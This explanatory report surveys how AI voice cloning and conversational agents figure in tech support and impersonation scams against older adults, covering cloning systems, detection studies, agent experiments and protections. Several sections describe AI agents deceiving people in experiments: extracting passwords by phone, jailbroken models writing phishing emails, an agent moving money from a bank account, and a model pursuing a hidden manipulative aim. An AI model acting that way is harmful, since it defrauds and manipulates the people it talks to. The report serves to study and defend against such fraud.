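The evidence suggests that human call centres still run most of these scams. There is no confirmed public case of an AI agent running a support scam from first contact to payment. In the cases where investigators describe the calls, people made or answered them. That could change without much warning, because the 2025 figures cover a year when voice agents were less capable than they are now. If AI callers spread, the FBI's 1.2% should rise as some victims notice them, but a flat share could also mean that the voices had become too convincing to notice.

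## What does voice cloning add to a support scam?

Voice cloning probably adds little to the typical support scam. The victim has never heard the supposed Microsoft technician before, so the caller only has to sound like a plausible support worker. A hired caller can do that, and increasingly an off-the-shelf synthetic voice can too. A clone is more useful to a criminal when the listener already knows the voice, such as a daughter's or a colleague's, or when a bank identifies its customers by voice.

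### How a model copies a voice

Cloning starts with a speech model that has learned from millions of hours of recordings how text sounds when people read it aloud. To copy someone, a component called a speaker encoder turns a short recording of that person into a list of numbers that describes their voice but not the words they said. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose list has 192 numbers. Given the list and any text, the speech model generates audio of that text in that voice.

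Some systems can instead clone a voice from the recording itself and its transcript. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), this preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation better, while using a list of numbers to represent the voice makes live cloning possible.

The Qwen model needs three seconds of audio. More audio helps up to a point. *Alania-2* (2026) reports that a similarity score for a Turkish system's clones rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a minute of audio, the system garbled nearly half the characters in the text. When the recording had background noise 12 decibels below the speech, the model skipped between 29% and 49% of the words. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, says scammers can take samples from videos people post on Instagram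 and TikTok, but a clip from a noisy party would make a poor clone.

Current systems start speaking almost at once. The Qwen model produces its first sound in 97 milliseconds, and ZONOS3-Mini takes 85 milliseconds on a data-centre chip and under 800 on a phone. These times don't include what conversational software needs to process the victim's words and compose a reply. Alternatively, a person can do the talking while software changes their voice. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter of this kind with a built-in delay of 20 milliseconds, excluding computing time.

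So a listener can infer very little from the speed of the replies. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man whose "wife" phoned to ask for a credit card number because she had forgotten her wallet. He thought the answers came too fast for AI and suspected a voice filter. It is unclear whether the caller used AI. He knew the call was fake because his wife was at home with him.

### Why a stranger's voice is usually enough

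The cases described so far fit the view that support scammers don't need voice clones. Polly Fehler and the Massachusetts victim both came to trust a voice they had never heard before, and the three impostors in the "phantom hacker" scam are also strangers to the victim.

The one exception is that a stranger's voice can become familiar during the scam, as it did for Fehler before the second payment. A gang with a clone of her caller's voice could have kept that relationship going after he left. There is no sign that this happened in her case or the others above.

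A cloned voice matters more inside an organisation, where employees may know each other's voices. In 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Arshad reports that the worker suspected phishing at first, but that the familiar faces and voices of apparent colleagues, all of them fake, reassured him. The nearest equivalent in support fraud would be a call that imitates someone the employee knows in the IT department. Even there, criminals often manage without a clone. Microsoft saw no use of AI by the ransomware group that posed as IT support in 2024.

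To pass a bank's voice check, the criminal would clone the customer's voice. Clark and colleagues used an automatic program to score how alike two recordings sound, from 0 to 100. Their clones scored 81.2 on average against the recording they copied, while a different genuine recording of the same person scored 73.8. The developers had partly trained the model on this score, which raised it by less than two points. On rougher everyday recordings, the genuine voices scored slightly higher than the clones, 79.3 against 77.3. These scores don't show that a clone would get through, because banks use their own software and can add other checks, but a bank that relied on likeness alone would be taking a big risk.

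Support scammers have less reason than other criminals to attack a voice check, because the victim often moves the money personally.

### What listeners can hear

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic voices are believable. It compared 40 real voices with clones of the same people and with 40 voices that a commercial system had invented. In each of three experiments, run in October 2024, 50 listeners aged 18 to 65 heard single sentences and labelled each voice as human or AI. The table shows how often listeners labelled each kind of voice human.

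| Voices in the experiment | Real voices | Clones | Invented voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and invented | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, but they were much better at detecting invented voices. This complicates the argument that support scammers have no use for cloning. A scammer who wants to sound like a real stranger might do better to copy a real person's voice than to invent one, and it would hardly matter whose voice it was.

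That advantage may already be shrinking, since the voices in the experiment are two years old. Listeners also rated the invented voices as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) before anyone told them that some were synthetic. People who call a company today may well expect a machine to answer, so a slightly artificial voice won't necessarily ruin the scam.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made AI voices on openings they wrote for fake calls about a bank account, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize. The scripts included the same "ums" and pauses for every speaker. For each script, one of two AI voices and one of two American men read it once calmly and once urgently. Twenty-two people judged the 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long.

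Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. With only four speakers, the score may be this low just because the two men sounded stilted when they read aloud. Still, this experiment is closer to a support scam than the others are, and its AI voices passed as human without copying anyone in particular.

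For cloned relatives, it matters more whether people mistake a clone for the person it copies. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was a clone of the other speaker. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time, so the listeners weren't agreeing to everything.

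Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They identified 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as real. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. The average clip lasted about five seconds, so a long phone call would give a victim more speech to judge, but a frightened victim, unlike the listeners, hasn't been asked to judge whether the voice is real.

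The listeners in this experiment didn't know the people they heard, but there is some evidence that knowing the speaker doesn't help. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which put accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one of them, researchers cloned the voice of a professor whom the listeners knew, and the listeners recognised the clone correctly in only 37% of cases. That experiment used only one professor, though, and a parent knows a child far better than a student knows a lecturer.

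It is unclear whether older listeners do worse. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77. But the listeners' average age was 35, so probably few were over 60, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large game-based study from 2022 in which older participants were easier to fool. Neither result is strong evidence of how well people in their seventies would detect this year's AI voices over a phone line.

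### A call to Martinez, California

One morning in May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro from an unknown number and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She then heard a voice sobbing, apologising and saying how scared it was, until the man cut it off. Del Mastro, a 64-year-old Navy veteran, was sure the voice was her daughter's. The man ordered her to stay silent, get dressed and leave the house.

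Del Mastro spent about five and a half hours following a caller's instructions and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The caller told her that her daughter would be waiting at a grocery store. When she found nobody there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day. Del Mastro described the call on 29 July at *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing. "It was absolutely her voice," she told the senators, according to the news agency report *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026).

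The main evidence that the voice was a clone is that she recognized it as her daughter's. ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026) states as fact that AI generated the voice. Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, is more careful, and police were still investigating in October. A clone is a plausible explanation, but a parent who has just heard the word "kidnapped" might also mistake a stranger's sobbing for her child's.

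Even if the voice was a clone, it spoke only briefly and didn't have to answer questions. A stranger gave the orders for the rest of the day. A support scammer could similarly use a relative's cloned voice to vouch for the technician when the victim has doubts, but none of the support cases described above involved this. The FBI counted just over $5 million in reported losses to distress calls in 2025, less than 0.3% of the total for tech support fraud.

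### Detection on telephone lines

Software can look for traces that speech models leave in audio, but telephone networks remove some of these traces by compressing sound and cutting off its highest and lowest frequencies. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) measured this with a fairly simple detector that uses 36 features of the sound. Compression raised the detector's equal error rate from 9.5% to 23.5%. This is the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real voices. The rate for a version with only four features rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the other 32 features no longer helped after compression.

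Larger detectors do better when their training data includes phone calls. In the Microsoft study *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti et al., 2025), 80 people role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using synthetic voices of their choice for the fraudulent ones. With the detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of real voices, the best all-round detector caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone line and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker.

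Because most callers are genuine, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can still flag more real customers than fakes. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls and 100 of them use a synthetic voice. The detector would catch about 88 of those and also flag about 1,000 real customers, so only about 8% of the flagged calls would be fakes. The bank could sensibly ask every flagged caller for more proof of identity, but it couldn't treat the flag as proof of fraud.

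There are still no independent results for commercial detectors on phone audio. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by a detector company, says that the benchmark's organiser, Podonos, has released two telephone versions of its 4,524 test clips, but nobody has published results for them.

Detecting AI voices at a bank's call centre protects the bank, but not the victim of a support scam, who is on a different call. A detector on the victim's phone would miss every human scammer. It would also flag the AI support agents of honest companies. Those agents need some other way to prove who they work for.

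### Consent checks

Cloning services could make misuse harder by checking that the speaker has consented. Arshad describes a test of six popular products that the non-profit Consumer Reports published in March 2025. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let the researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. These four had no technical check for consent and only required users to tick a box saying they had the legal right to copy the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made it harder to clone a voice without consent.

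Ticking a box to confirm consent won't stop a criminal, so stronger checks would probably reduce the number of scams that clone a daughter's voice. They would do less against people with some technical skill, who can download capable cloning models such as the Qwen model and ZONOS3-Mini and run them on a laptop without asking a company for permission. Consent checks would do least against support scams, because a criminal who picks a stock voice from a menu isn't copying anyone who could refuse.

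## Can a conversational agent run the whole scam without a person?

A conversational agent can probably run a short, simple scam without a person, but probably not yet the long ones that empty a savings account. In experiments, AI agents have talked people into reading out passwords and moved money out of a real bank account. But each experiment tested only part of the scam, and none tested an agent guiding a confused person around a computer. People also still do much of the work of getting the stolen money out.

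### Getting a response

Many support scams begin with an email, and AI can write those about as well as people can. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers knew only that they had joined a study about emails. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

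The 12 clicks came from 268 emails, a rate of 4.5% per email. That is slightly lower than the 5.67% in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), in which employees received almost 118,000 ordinary simulated phishing emails. The comparison is rough because the people and the messages were different, but it doesn't suggest that AI made the emails unusually effective or that older people were unusually easy to fool. Heiding and Lermen sent no emails written by people, so their experiment can't settle either point, and someone who clicks a link may still not send money.

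*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested AI on spear phishing, in which each message is tailored to its recipient. 54% of recipients clicked on emails that AI wrote and sent, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group of emails. Support scammers usually send everyone the same renewal notice, so they should expect a click rate closer to 12%.

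### Holding the phone call

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI caller from commercial services and tested it on 240 people. Vishing is phishing by voice. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and had a sheet of public and confidential details. The AI phoned three times, and in one call it tried to get something confidential. It posed as a partner company's chief executive, a human resources officer or an IT support specialist who needed the secretary's password.

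Overall, 52% of participants gave the information away. The fake IT specialist was the least successful of the three, getting passwords in 35 of 80 calls (44%). Warnings helped a lot. Among participants told only to be professional, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of those told that criminals had already targeted the company by phone.

These rates don't predict how real victims would behave. The participants had nothing of their own to lose, and a secretary's job is to be helpful. The experiment also had no human callers to compare with the AI. Still, it shows that a 2024 system could hold a conversation in pursuit of a goal the other person didn't know.

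When the researchers revealed after the calls that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Some of these claims are probably hindsight. But if even half are true, quite a few people gave confidential information to a caller they knew was a machine. A scam agent may therefore not need to pass as human.

The system often paused for about two seconds before replying, talked over people and started speaking at any silence. Today's faster speech models should shorten the pauses. AI voices have also become harder to tell from human ones. In the 2026 listening test by Bhatti and colleagues, people who mistook one for the other were often fairly confident.

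*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could carry out a complete scam conversation. The agent, run on three models, played the scammer in 300 text conversations, and a simple scripted program played a victim who was compliant, skeptical or cautious. The stories involved medical insurance, prizes, impersonated officials, jobs and government benefits, but not tech support. A run counted as a full success if the agent completed all four of its planned steps without refusing or losing the thread. The full success rate ranged from 43% to 74%, depending on the model and the story.

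The scripted victims could not really be persuaded, so those figures measure whether a model can keep a scam going and give little evidence of whether anyone would fall for it. The figures also don't match the reported number of runs. Badhe reports 20 runs for each combination of model and story, so every percentage should be a multiple of five, but the published ones include 59% and 74%. Five human raters read 50 of the agent's transcripts and 50 from real scam calls, and rated the agent's slightly less persuasive, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.9.

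AI companies train their models to refuse this kind of work. Refusals stopped some requests in these experiments, but not reliably. Heiding and Lermen found large differences between companies' models.

### Persuading

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them on British policy questions, and measured how far each one moved a person's opinion on a 100-point scale. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary paid volunteers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions.

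The AI's main advantage was that it could write more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

A phone call imposes much the same limit. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and no caller could talk for that long at every turn. An agent is probably less persuasive, relative to a person, on the phone than in a chat window. But a scammer would otherwise use a hired caller with a script, not a world champion debater. The slowed-down AI still moved people about twice as far as the ordinary volunteers did, though the two were tested in separate experiments.

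People in the conversations were also poor at noticing false claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and those who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up.

Changing someone's opinion on housing policy is different from getting them to pay, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested fundraising. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person relative to an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

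Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Some of their 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after getting advice from ChatGPT-5.5, advice from another person or no advice. People rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

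The two results are consistent if the agent's goal is what matters. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise money, while Maier and colleagues told theirs to advise, and it mostly went along with what the person already wanted. Trusting an agent doesn't automatically change what people do with their money, but a scammer would instruct the agent to change it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested something closer to fraud by giving Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, such as steering people towards one of two invented investment funds. People who talked with it were more likely to switch funds, and to stake a small bonus on their choice, than people who read cards with the same slant. With invented health supplements, the AI made no significant difference to whether people spent their bonus. Results in India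 also differed from those in Britain and the United States, so it is hard to say how the same agent would affect a pensioner in Ohio.

Shopping experiments suggest the same. In the most effective condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Almost all of this evidence comes from text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included a spoken version, in which AI changed the views of 24 people more than control conversations did. Those people could read a transcript as they talked, which a victim on the phone can't do. The stakes were modest in every persuasion experiment, because ethics boards would not let researchers frighten people into moving their savings.

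### Remembering the victim

An agent that returned to a victim after two months, as Polly Fehler's fake technician did, would need to remember what it had said and still sound like the same person.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested this for romance scams, in which the criminal builds a relationship before asking for money. For seven days, 22 people texted with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that kept a summary of each day's conversation. Participants trusted the agent more than the human partner and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

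On the last day, each partner asked the participants to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did it for the AI and four for the human. The gap was only six people, and the partners recommended different apps. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers would probably do better. Still, the experiment is more relevant to support scams than its subject suggests, because a fake technician also needs the victim to install something on request.

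### Working the computer

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an agent could carry out the technical steps of a scam while talking. They gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, a voice and control of a web browser, and had it attempt each of five scams five times. They counted a run as a success only if they could confirm the result on the real website, for example, by checking that the money had left the bank account.

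| Scam | Successes in five runs | Average length of a successful call | Cost of a successful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Tax impostor asking for a gift card | 1 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |

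The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 runs, or 36%. Many runs failed because the agent misheard a username or password, and others failed because the bank's website was complicated. The $2.51 cost of a successful bank transfer leaves out failed calls, so the true cost was higher.

A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the experiment tested whether the agent could carry out the scam's actions, not whether it could persuade someone, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They also expected later agents to do better, and they were surely right, because GPT-4o is several generations old and agents have become far better at using websites since then. A success rate of one in five on a bank transfer is very weak evidence of what an agent could do in late 2026.

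A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested whether an agent could get access to a victim's computer and work on it. The agent in this experiment used its own browser and a login that the victim had read out. A fake technician usually works on the victim's computer, and first has to get a worried person to find a program, type in a code and click the right button.

The 2024 phone experiment suggests why running the whole scam without a person could be hard. One participant complained that the AI jumped in whenever they went quiet to look something up, and it often interrupted people who were spelling out a password. A tech support scam victim will also go quiet often, for example while looking for an icon. But honest companies want support agents that can wait while a customer looks for a button, so this ability will probably improve even if no criminal works on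 it.

### What cheaper conversations change

A scam makes money on average if its success rate is higher than *c*/*L*, where *c* is the scammer's cost per conversation and *L* is the amount a successful conversation brings in. If a victim pays $500 and a hired caller's time costs $10 per conversation, the caller has to succeed more than 2% of the time. If a conversational agent costs $0.50 per conversation, it has to succeed more than 0.1% of the time.

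The $10 and $0.50 figures are only illustrations, but Figueiredo and colleagues measured what their AI calls cost. The malicious calls averaged $0.39 and lasted 109 seconds. Real support scam calls can last much longer, so the table also shows the cost of an hour at the same rate.

| Conversation | Cost | Success rate needed if a victim pays $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired caller (illustration) | $10 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
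| AI agent (illustration) | $0.50 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| AI agent, 109 seconds at 2024 prices | $0.39 | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| AI agent, one hour at 2024 prices | $12.70 | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |

So the AI was very cheap for a short call and possibly more expensive than a person for a long one. Insiders from romance scam compounds also told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked workers' labour was still cheaper than AI. That may change, since a commercial voice service made up 72% of the cost of the 2024 calls and free voice models have since appeared. Without the voice service, an hour would have cost about $3.60, plus the cost of running a replacement.

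Scammers already limit how many people they talk to. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many email scammers said they were from Nigeria when that story was already notorious. He argued that sending emails costs almost nothing, but dealing with replies takes time. Most people who answer a believable email will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd email puts those people off at the start and leaves mainly the most gullible, who are worth the scammer's time.

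The example below uses invented numbers to show how cheaper conversations change this. Suppose a scammer can send one of two emails to the same list of people, each victim pays $500, and an AI agent persuades as many people as a human would.

| Email | Replies | Replies that lead to payment | Profit with $10 conversations | Profit with $0.39 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 200 | 40 | $18,000 | $19,922 |
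| Believable | 5,000 | 90 | –$5,000 | $43,050 |

A scammer who hires callers sends the absurd email. Using the AI agent instead, the scammer earns more than twice as much by sending the believable one, and 50 more people whose doubts used to make them unprofitable lose money. Even if the agent persuaded only half as many people as a caller would, the believable email would earn $20,550, still more than the absurd one earns with hired callers.

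Gressel and colleagues found the same kind of filtering in romance scams. Workers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept raising doubts. If an agent did the talking, a gang would have less reason to drop these people, so being slightly sceptical or having little money would protect them less than it does now.

This applies less to support scams than to cold calls. People who recognise a pop-up as fake don't call the number on it, so the callers are already filtered. Support scams can also take much more than $500 from a victim. The average loss in a support fraud complaint to the FBI was about $44,700 in 2025, so even conversations costing $100 each would roughly break even if one in 450 succeeded. Unreported small losses would lower that average, but the cost of callers can't have done much to prevent the largest thefts. Cheap agents would do more to make small thefts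 worthwhile, along with cold calls and calls in languages that a gang's staff don't speak.

### Phones, couriers and cash

If conversations become almost free, scammers will run into other limits, such as getting people to answer the phone. In the 2024 phone experiment, 20 volunteers let a call go to an answering machine even though they had given the researchers their numbers, were expecting the calls and could earn money by answering. Strangers would answer less often, and phone companies can block a number that calls thousands of people. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about messaging, where identity checks may stop a persuasive AI from reaching the people it is instructed to persuade.

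Even if a conversational agent costs nothing to run, the scammer still needs a way to reach victims. Pop-ups and fake adverts get victims to make the call, but the scammer then depends on web pages, adverts and a working phone number, all of which companies can take down.

The other limit is collecting the money. Gangs rely on money mules, people who receive stolen money or carry it for them. If an agent doubles the number of victims who are ready to hand over cash, the gang needs about twice as many couriers, and each one risks arrest. In the Massachusetts case, police arrested the driver, but the man who had done the talking stayed unidentified.

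The insiders also said that senior specialists take over to extract large sums, because a mistake at that point would waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue even if AI takes over the earlier conversations, which occupied 87% of the staff at one operation they examined. A gang could then replace most of its staff but would still need a few skilled people.

How much the need to move money limits a gang depends on how victims pay. Cryptocurrency payments don't require a courier, and complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for more than half of the support fraud losses reported to the FBI. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in four years through accounts linked to scams, so moving stolen cryptocurrency is not a rare skill. But victims have to buy the cryptocurrency first, and because many older people have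 never done that, someone has to stay on the line and talk them through it.

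## Why do older adults lose more, and what protects them during a call?

Older adults report losing money to fraud less often than younger adults do, but they lose more when it happens. According to the FTC, about 74% of the fraud reports that people aged 60 and over filed in 2024 involved no financial loss, and Rijo reports the same share for 2025. Tech support scams are the largest exception. Allowing for the size of each age group, older adults were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to one in 2024. The next largest gap was for prize and lottery scams, at nearly three times.

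It is fairly easy to explain why older people lose so much, but harder to say why so many of them fall for this particular scam.

### Savings and the telephone

Older people have more to lose. Novak notes that baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth and millennials about 11%. The two generations are similar in size, so the average boomer has four to five times as much wealth as the average millennial.

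The gap in fraud losses is much smaller. According to *$12.5 Billion Reported Lost to Scams and Fraud in 2024*, from AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, people in their 60s reported losing $1.18 billion that year and people in their 30s $810 million. The two groups filed about the same number of reports, so the older group lost about 46% more per report. Larger savings alone could explain the difference, and older adults may be losing a smaller share of what they own, though they have less time to earn the money back.

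The telephone probably matters too. Among older adults who lost money in 2024, the median loss was $2,210 when the fraud began with a phone call and $650 when it began on social media. People aged 80 and over reported far more losses from phone calls than from any other kind of contact. A caller, unlike an advert, can answer each doubt as it comes up. But social media losses include many fake online shops, where people usually spend little, so some of the gap reflects the type of fraud rather than the telephone.

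### Why this scam in particular?

A greater willingness to report fraud can't be the main reason for the fivefold gap between older and younger adults in tech support scams. It would raise older adults' numbers for every type of fraud, yet they report fewer losses than younger adults overall, and fewer to online shopping, investment and job scams. The FTC suggests that older adults may be better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report frauds that cost them nothing, or both.

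Microsoft's surveys, by contrast, found that younger adults were more likely to lose money to tech support scams. Microsoft (2021) reported that about one in ten millennials and one in ten members of Generation Z who encountered a scam lost money to it. AARP gives the full breakdown: 12% of millennials, 11% of Generation Z, 6% of Generation X and 2% of people aged 54 and over. AARP describes these as shares of the people who kept dealing with the scammer, while Microsoft counts everyone who encountered a scam.

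If the survey and the FTC's figures were both right, and all ages encountered these scams equally often, older victims would have to be 20 or 30 times as likely as younger ones to complain to the FTC, which is hard to believe. A survey about computer use probably misses many older people who are uneasy with computers, and this one is five years old and covers several countries. As a rough check, people aged 60 and over filed 53% of the tech support complaints to the FBI that gave an age in 2025. They make up about three in ten American adults, so they were about two and a half times as likely as younger adults to complain. The gap is probably real but smaller than the FTC's figure suggests.

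There is little direct evidence that older adults lose more because they are unfamiliar with technology, though the explanation is plausible, since someone who doesn't know what a virus warning looks like can't easily dismiss a fake one. Microsoft's survey found that people who lost money tended to overestimate their computer skills and took more risks online, such as using file-sharing sites. Overconfidence may be as dangerous as unfamiliarity, at least among younger people, who made up most of the survey's victims.

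### Who believes the caller?

The studies introduced in *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reach no consensus on whether older people are easier to deceive in general. Much of the earlier evidence comes from asking people whether they have been defrauded, which misses victims who have forgotten, are ashamed to say so or never found out.

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, avoided that problem by running a fake scam. In late 2021 they sent letters from an invented government agency to 644 people in the Chicago area with an average age of 85.6. A live agent then phoned each of them up to twice about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits file.

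| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answered the phone nor called | 441 | 68.5% |
| Talked to the agent but were sceptical | 97 | 15.1% |
| Talked without scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

Most people avoided the scam by not picking up, but just over half of those who talked to the agent believed the story. Nearly three quarters of those who believed it gave out personal information, and about 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

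Of the 17 people who called the number in the letter themselves, 12 (71%) believed the agent, compared with 94 of the 186 (51%) who answered a call. With so few callers, the difference could be chance, but it fits the worry that people who dial the number on a pop-up already half believe the scammer's story.

The believers knew less about scams than people who never engaged, averaging 2.55 compared with 2.17 on a scale from 1 (most aware) to 7 (least aware). They also scored lower than the sceptics on a financial quiz (73% compared with 80%) and were more likely to have dementia (14% compared with 4%). Still, 91 of the 106 believers did not have dementia, so a protection designed only for people with a diagnosis would miss most of the people who need it.

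In Yu and colleagues' study, loneliness, social networks and general trust in others made no detectable difference to how people responded. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) also found no difference in trust between victims and non-victims among 151 Canadians aged 60 to 90, although victims rated their own mental abilities lower. These results count against the stereotype that older victims are lonely and trusting. But Yu and colleagues tested only one or two short calls. Isolation might matter more later in a scam, when the scammer has spent weeks telling the victim to keep a secret and nobody else is around to notice.

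The evidence on cognitive decline is mixed. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024) tested people with simulated phishing emails they didn't know to expect, and links vulnerability to older age, lower cognition and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. By contrast, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* compared 50 older Japanese adults who had cognitive decline with 51 who didn't, and found that within the group with decline, people with better cognition scored as more vulnerable to scams. One possible reason is that following a scammer's instructions takes some cognitive ability, though a questionnaire can't confirm that.

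Age itself may not predict much about who falls victim to fraud. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running American survey of people over 50, in which the share who said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. In a subgroup of 304 people, a six-question scale of money worries, answered in 2018, predicted who would report fraud by 2022, while age and income didn't. But the subgroup's average age was 62, and only 19 people in it reported fraud, so the study could easily have missed an effect that begins at 80.

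### Before the conversation starts

The easiest place to stop a tech support scam is the fake warning page. Browsers have long checked each address against a list of known bad sites, but criminals can replace pages quickly, so the list is always a little behind.

Since 2025, Microsoft's Edge and Google's Chrome have also been able to use a small model on the user's computer to check the page itself for signs of a fake warning, such as taking over the whole screen. If Edge finds them, it leaves full-screen mode, silences the alarm and asks whether the user wants to continue. The check works even on pages that nobody has reported yet, and leaving full-screen mode shows the user that the computer hasn't frozen.

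These tools give up fairly little privacy because most of the analysis happens on the user's machine, and a false alarm takes one click to dismiss. It is much harder to know how many thefts they prevent. Companies can most easily publish the number of pages blocked, but most people who see a fake warning ignore it anyway, so the number of victims saved must be far smaller.

Some phones, including recent iPhones, can screen calls by asking unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings. This could help, since in the Chicago experiment the 441 people who never spoke to the agent gave nothing away. The drawback is occasionally missing a call from a hospital or a new doctor.

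Call screening is less effective against tech support scams than against other phone fraud, because the victim usually places the call. It may also fail against the second impostor in a "phantom hacker" scam, because the victim is already expecting that call.

Some older people are very good at screening calls themselves. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* (2026), which reports interviews in Hong Kong, describes a caller who told one participant that they had won a lucky draw, then asked for their name and identity card number. The participant replied that the organisers of a draw would already have the name of anyone who had entered. This is a good general test, because a company that rings about an account should already know whose account it is.

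### Software that listens to the call

Software can follow a call as it happens and warn the potential victim. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested five language models on this task. Speech recognition turned the call into text, and after each speaker's turn, the model read the conversation so far and answered "fraud" or "safe". In a second version, the model could also answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation.

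The researchers used two sets of Chinese transcripts. One came from recordings of real scam calls and ordinary calls on public video sites. The other contained invented calls, including harmless ones written to include suspicious words. The table shows the share of each model's alarms that were correct in the invented calls, where false alarms were the main problem, and the share of real scam calls that each model caught.

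| Model | Correct alarms, must decide | Correct alarms, may wait | Real scams caught, must decide | Real scams caught, may wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 80% | 98% | 94% |
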